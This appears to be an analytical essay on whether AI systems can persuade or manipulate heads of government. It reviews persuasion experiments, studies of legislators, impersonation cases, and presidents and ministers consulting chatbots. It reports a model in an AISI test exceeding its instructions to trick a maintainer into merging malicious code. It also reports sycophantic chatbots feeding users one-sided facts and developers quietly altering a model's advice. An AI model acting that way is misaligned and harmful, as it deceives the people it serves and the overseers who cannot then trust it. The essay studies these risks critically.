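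In the newer study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

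Leaders, unlike volunteers in an online survey, have staff who can check claims. If 7 of an AI's 37 claims are false and an official checks 5 at random, the chance of finding at least one falsehood is about 67 percent, and one may be enough to discredit the source. An AI facing such checks would do better to make fewer claims or to make sure they were true. That might make it less persuasive, but it could still choose only truths that favoured its side, and checking individual facts would not reveal the omissions.

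### From paid volunteers to the real world

Hackenburg and colleagues partly accept the sceptics' complaint that paid, attentive volunteers may be easier to persuade than other people. They could point out that AI had the lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but every subgroup consisted of volunteers. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. AI may not have the same lead over someone the listener already trusts, and leaders get most of their advice from people they know.

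The effects also fade. AISI's researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The 0.4 points that remained of the human persuaders' effect could be chance. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The remaining 1.9 points do help answer another objection, that participants merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, because people have little reason to keep that up for ten months.

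Fading on this scale makes persuasion almost useless for a campaign that talks to voters in January about an election in November. It matters much less if a leader can sign an order the same afternoon. A treaty falls in between, because the president has to stay in favour through months of negotiation and ratification while ministers and allies argue against it. The persuader could talk to the president again, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain the effect or add to it.

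Even the immediate effect might not change a decision. Suppose a leader supports a proposal if he rates it above 50, and a conversation adds 13.9 points to every leader's rating. A leader who starts at 40 changes sides, but one who starts at 20 ends up at about 34 and still opposes it. The conversation would convert about 28 percent of opponents if their ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 50, but none if they were all below 30. The average effect in an experiment is therefore a poor guide to the chance of steering a particular leader, which depends heavily on how close he already is to agreeing.

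Changing what someone does may also require a different approach from changing their opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated and conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. An AI that is very good at convincing a president that an agreement is sensible might be worse at getting him to sign it.

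Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in experiments so far, though people might still start to dismiss arguments that they know come from a machine.

Tadepalli thinks the gap between the laboratory and the real world is decisive. Linch also sees a gap, and places AI models from mid-2026 between professional and peak human ability in the laboratory but considerably lower outside it. The gap may exist because the experiments measure one narrow skill, winning over a stranger in a single conversation, and leave out others, such as earning trust over months or choosing the right moment.

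The effects may also appear in operations against much smaller targets, rather than in elections and mass propaganda. AISI's review describes state-linked groups that have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. It also describes one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests, in the summer of 2026, in which a model went beyond its instructions and tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code.

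The maintainer, like a hiring manager, is closer to a head of government than to a voter in that the outcome depended on one person's decision. Neither kind of deception obviously depends on a psychological profile, and an opinion poll would not detect either. Without a count of failed attempts, these cases show that AI can work against individuals but not how often it does.

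## What happens when the target is an official

We can learn little about ministers from results on volunteers unless ministers respond in roughly the same way. Nobody has randomised messages to heads of government, but researchers have run a fair number of experiments on legislators and local politicians. Politicians respond to surveys much as other people do, but the results are less consistent when they have to cast a real vote.

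### Politicians in experiments

Joshua Kertzer made the broadest comparison in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and ordinary citizens, and compared how much each treatment changed the two groups' answers. Only 19 of the 162 comparisons (11.7 percent) showed a statistically significant difference after he corrected for multiple comparisons. Elites and citizens also held similar views on foreign policy once he adjusted for demographic differences. The experimental result held in many of the robustness tests that Guntermann and Lenz ran in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (2022).

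This is decent evidence that high office doesn't make people immune to ordinary influences. It is weaker evidence that politicians and citizens respond identically, because few politicians answer surveys. Suppose an experiment has 100 politicians and 1,000 citizens and treats half of each group. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' treatment effects only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. Most effects in survey experiments are smaller than that.

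Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), and found them at least as prone to common errors as other people. The politicians were more inclined to persist with a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever option the researchers described as existing policy. The wording of a choice also strongly affected how much risk they would take. By contrast, the political scientists Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor had argued in 2013 that experience makes elites better at strategic bargaining than the students on whom psychologists usually test their theories.

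These errors could help or hinder a persuader. Reluctance to waste past sacrifices makes a president easier to persuade to continue a losing war and harder to persuade to end it. The effect of wording helps whoever drafts the options, usually an official and increasingly one using an AI system.

AI seems to out-persuade people largely by making more factual claims, but another study adds to the doubt that this advantage carries over to officials. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their existing views, and extra evidence made them rely on those views more, not less as the researchers had expected. If this holds in conversation, an AI that makes 37 claims to a minister with firm opinions might do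 worse than one that makes three. The study doesn't settle the matter, though, because the politicians only read figures and had no one to answer their objections.

Correcting a politician's facts may also leave their policy positions unchanged. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *elites misperceive the public*, Adam Thal says he found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents are struggling financially. Telling them the truth did not really change their opinions.

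### From opinions to votes

Field experiments are closer to steering because they measure what legislators do in office. For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan worked with advocacy groups whose supporters emailed randomly selected New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill. The emails raised support by roughly 20 percentage points. Bergan and Richard Cole later tested constituents' phone calls to Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill and found an effect of about 12 points.

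Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) polled more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a budget proposal. They then sent a random half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts, without asking them for anything. The members who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments in two state legislatures, in which advocacy groups lobbied randomly chosen legislators. The lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' support for the groups' bills.

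The successful messages may have worked because they told legislators something about their own voters, while a lobbyist's opinion of a bill is no surprise. This would fit Binder's view that persuasion mostly works by showing people where their interests lie. The results could also be due to chance. With 35 legislators in each half of a chamber and no adjustment for party, a study would need a true effect of about 33 points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The early positive results, like Salvi's, may therefore be overestimates.

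An AI's skill in conversation makes no difference if an official refuses to meet or sends a junior aide instead. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. When the request described the donors only as constituents, 2.4 percent of offices made a member of Congress or a chief of staff available, compared with 12.5 percent when it mentioned their donations.

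Letters reach officials more easily. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The reply rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the students'. Replies don't show that the emails changed votes, but fake letters could mislead legislators about what voters want, the one type of information that seems to influence them. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 politicians and found that state politicians of both parties already dramatically overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. Broockman and Skovron suspect this is partly because conservatives contact politicians more.

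Mail probably has less influence on a prime minister, who has pollsters and doesn't read the post, than on a backbencher. Experiments on backbenchers are therefore only a limited guide to heads of government, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can persuade a serving politician.

### GoLaxy's files on members of Congress

Some of the best public evidence that anyone is preparing to target individual American politicians with AI comes from the internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described the documents in August 2025. By their account, GoLaxy had collected data on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. The documents also described a system that would use AI to profile people, write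 messages tailored to them and send those messages from realistic fake accounts.

The documents are evidence of interest and data collection. Goldstein and Benson also thought GoLaxy's technology had played a part in campaigns about Hong Kong and Taiwan. But the published material does not show that anyone sent a tailored message to any of the 117 members, or that a member changed a vote because of one. GoLaxy disputed the account and said it did not specifically target American officials.

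Companies that sell influence also have reasons to exaggerate. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, boasted of psychological profiles that could sway American voters in 2016. Britain's information regulator examined the company's records and found mostly standard commercial techniques, along with signs that some employees doubted the company's publicity. GoLaxy's documents may be more candid because the company did not mean to publish them, but they were still written to sell a product to officials who might buy it.

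Even a working system might gain little from the profiles. Personal details have added less than a point to AI's persuasiveness in the largest experiments, and a politician's public statements may not reveal his private fears. The profiles may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, which was also the most plausible use for the digital twins of senators.

### Impersonation

An impersonator exploits the trust a leader already has in someone else. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that someone pretending to be Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been contacting senators, governors and business executives. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers. The impersonator asked one recipient for a list of people the president might pardon and another for a cash transfer.

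The next month, someone using an AI-generated voice posed as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. According to a State Department cable, the impersonator contacted at least five people through the messaging app Signal: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts were unsophisticated and had failed. In December 2025 the FBI warned that people were still impersonating senior American officials, and traced the activity back to 2023.

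Impersonators can also fake live video. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, took a video call from someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently the Ukrainian foreign minister. The caller pressed him on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions out of character and ended the call.

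Impersonators had already deceived leaders without AI. In 2023, two Russian pranksters posing as an African Union official got through to the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who told them there was a lot of fatigue over the war in Ukraine. A far more dangerous hoax occurred in November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* later reported that a man claiming to be India's foreign minister had phoned President Zardari of Pakistan and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, phoned the real minister, who told her he had not made the call.

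The 2008 caller achieved the effect people fear from a superhuman persuader with one telephone call and apparently no special insight into Zardari. He needed a believable identity and a moment when the threat was plausible. AI makes the identity easier to fake, since a convincing voice no longer requires a talented mimic. One call to the real person still exposes the deception, so impersonation is better suited to extracting a secret or provoking a hasty order than to bringing about a decision that takes weeks.

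We can't estimate from the public cases how often attempts to steer officials succeed, because victims who find out have reasons to keep quiet and those who never find out can't report anything.

### Trump and Grok

An adviser whom a leader consults willingly doesn't need a false identity. In December 2025 Donald Trump met Elon Musk privately in the Oval Office and spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. The account comes from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), an interview Time published on 1 October, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the passage. At the time, Trump was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs. He asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

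An official who was there said Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and celebrations broke out. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The account of Grok's answer rests on that one unnamed official. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that the answer changed Trump's decision, and AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. By December Trump had sent an aircraft carrier to the Caribbean and confirmed that he had authorised covert CIA action in Venezuela. If a forecaster had put the chance of a move against Maduro at 60 percent before the meeting, the conversation could have raised that by at most 40 percentage points, and it may not have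 raised it at all.

A leader who chooses what to ask a chatbot can get entirely true answers and still hear only one side. Trump reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react and got a reasonable reply, but his choice of question may have mattered more than the answer. If he had asked who would govern the country afterwards, or how other Latin American governments would respond, an equally accurate chatbot might have given him reasons to hesitate. The passage reports only one exchange about Venezuela, so he may have asked those questions too.

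Trump admired Grok afterwards, but a correct answer about Maduro's unpopularity was only weak evidence that Grok was a good adviser. That he was unpopular was common knowledge, since tallies collected by the opposition indicated that he had lost the 2024 election heavily. Suppose an excellent adviser would get such a question right 95 percent of the time and a mediocre one 80 percent. Someone who first thought Grok was equally likely to be either should have raised their estimate of the chance that it was excellent from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 percent. People usually give an adviser much more credit than that after a success, especially if the adviser told them what they hoped to hear.

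On 28 October two senior Democratic congressmen, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to ask Trump whether he had been taking advice from Grok. In the letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they argued that official questions to chatbots and the answers are presidential records that the law requires him to preserve. They objected that Trump consulted Grok but not Congress, and warned that private chatbots could expose secrets and that a chatbot's owner can alter its advice. They asked for a briefing by 11 November on his use of AI and on who outside the government could see the conversations. According to AFP, a White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records it has to.

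The letter is an attack by political opponents, and its suspicion of Musk's motives doesn't fit the episode very well. It cites his business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, but an owner trying to please China is unlikely to have had his chatbot encourage Maduro's capture.

The concern about ownership is still sound in general. In July 2025, after Musk had Grok adjusted to be less "politically correct", it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". People noticed because the change was so crude. If Grok were adjusted only to change which facts it mentions first about, say, a tariff on electric cars, a president who asked about the tariff in private would have little chance of noticing.

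### Other leaders who ask chatbots

Like Trump, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson has used AI tools. According to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT* (2025), he told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used them in his work for a second opinion, including what other people had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view is about the most sensible way for a politician to use ChatGPT, though critics objected that nobody had voted for it.

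In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked it why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In November 2026, after The Mail on Sunday published photographs, Downing Street confirmed that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft of Prime Minister Andy Burnham's speech to Welsh Labour. The government said it had not used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*.

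These uses are mostly mundane, which is somewhat reassuring. We know about them because a politician volunteered the information, a journalist made a legal request, or a photographer was nearby. Such cases likely overrepresent harmless questions and open governments, since an autocrat who asks a chatbot whether his generals are loyal won't disclose it.

Small requests can also have larger effects than they seem to. Feedback on a speech may change how firmly a leader commits to a policy, and the politicians in Sheffer's experiments were unusually reluctant to abandon a course they had started.

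### Advisers that agree

Cheng and colleagues showed that flattering answers make people surer of themselves in personal quarrels. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' political views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were highly biased.

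Flattery made people more extreme and more certain by giving them one-sided facts. Its validation, such as praise for the person's opinion, mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. One-sided facts are also harder for a leader's staff to catch than praise is.

The harm comes from mistaking a flatterer for a frank adviser. Suppose a president asks an adviser whether a military plan is sound. A frank adviser endorses 75 percent of sound plans and 25 percent of unsound ones, while a flatterer endorses 95 percent of sound plans and 85 percent of unsound ones. The frank adviser's endorsement triples the odds that the plan is sound, but the flatterer's raises them by only about 12 percent. If the president asks several times and treats each answer as independent, the gap between the two odds grows quickly.

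| Endorsements received | Confidence if the adviser is frank | Confidence justified by a flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 82% | 63% |
| 2 | 93% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 68% |

A president who mistakes the flatterer for a frank adviser therefore becomes almost certain of a plan that has about a one in three chance of being unsound. These figures are invented, and even a frank chatbot's answers to the same question wouldn't be independent of each other.

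The developer can also make a model more or less agreeable without the leader knowing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. It said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback, such as approval of individual answers. Any head of government using ChatGPT that week would have been consulting a more obsequious model. People noticed the change because it was large, as they did when Grok praised Hitler.

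It is unclear how much of this applies to leaders. Rathje's participants were members of the public, and some presidents have long experience with flatterers and discount what they hear. But Kertzer's results give no general reason to expect leaders to be different, and people who are wary of human flatterers may be less wary of software with no apparent motive.

### Protections and what defeats them

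A leader's staff can stop bad information, sometimes only just in time. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the American military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military began planning a response. It prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to a letter from congressmen. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that the story comes from four anonymous sources.

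This was apparently an honest mistake, but it looked like ordinary intelligence by the time commanders saw it. Checking worked because the claim was about a physical cargo. If the chatbot had exaggerated how likely China was to back down when challenged, officials would have had nothing comparable to check.

The letter also cites a Bloomberg investigation that attributed an American strike on an Iranian school, which killed at least 123 children, partly to overreliance on AI. If that is right, checking failed. AFP notes that neither episode proves that Grok played a role.

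Rival advisers are better placed than fact-checkers to notice what a briefing leaves out, because each has a reason to raise what the others omit. But they are much less useful if they all consult the same AI system. Suppose three advisers each give the wrong recommendation 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8 percent of the time (0.20³), so a president has good reason to trust their agreement. If all three rely on one model and repeat its errors, they will all be wrong 20 percent of the time, and the president can't tell from their agreement alone which case applies.

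Governments could reduce this risk by buying from more than one supplier, though models from different companies may share some errors because they are trained on much the same text. Having some advisers form a view before they consult any model would be more useful. Asking advisers afterwards how much the AI influenced them is unlikely to reveal much, since few of the specialists in Herdagdelen's trial mentioned the agent.

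Verification works best against impersonation. Rice's call to Delhi required someone who doubted the first call and could reach the real minister in the middle of the night, but it took no psychological insight or advanced technology. A ruler who has cut himself off from foreign colleagues and whose officials are afraid to question him may have nobody to make that call. Isolation also removes the aide who would have asked why the president was so sure about Venezuela.

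Private use defeats all of these protections, because staff can't check an answer they never see and rivals can't dispute it. A secure government chatbot would protect the president's secrets from outsiders, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone else saw its answers. Keeping the records, as Raskin and Garcia demand, would help a good deal, but only afterwards. A researcher with the president's questions, the answers and the dates could at least see whether he had made up his mind before he asked.
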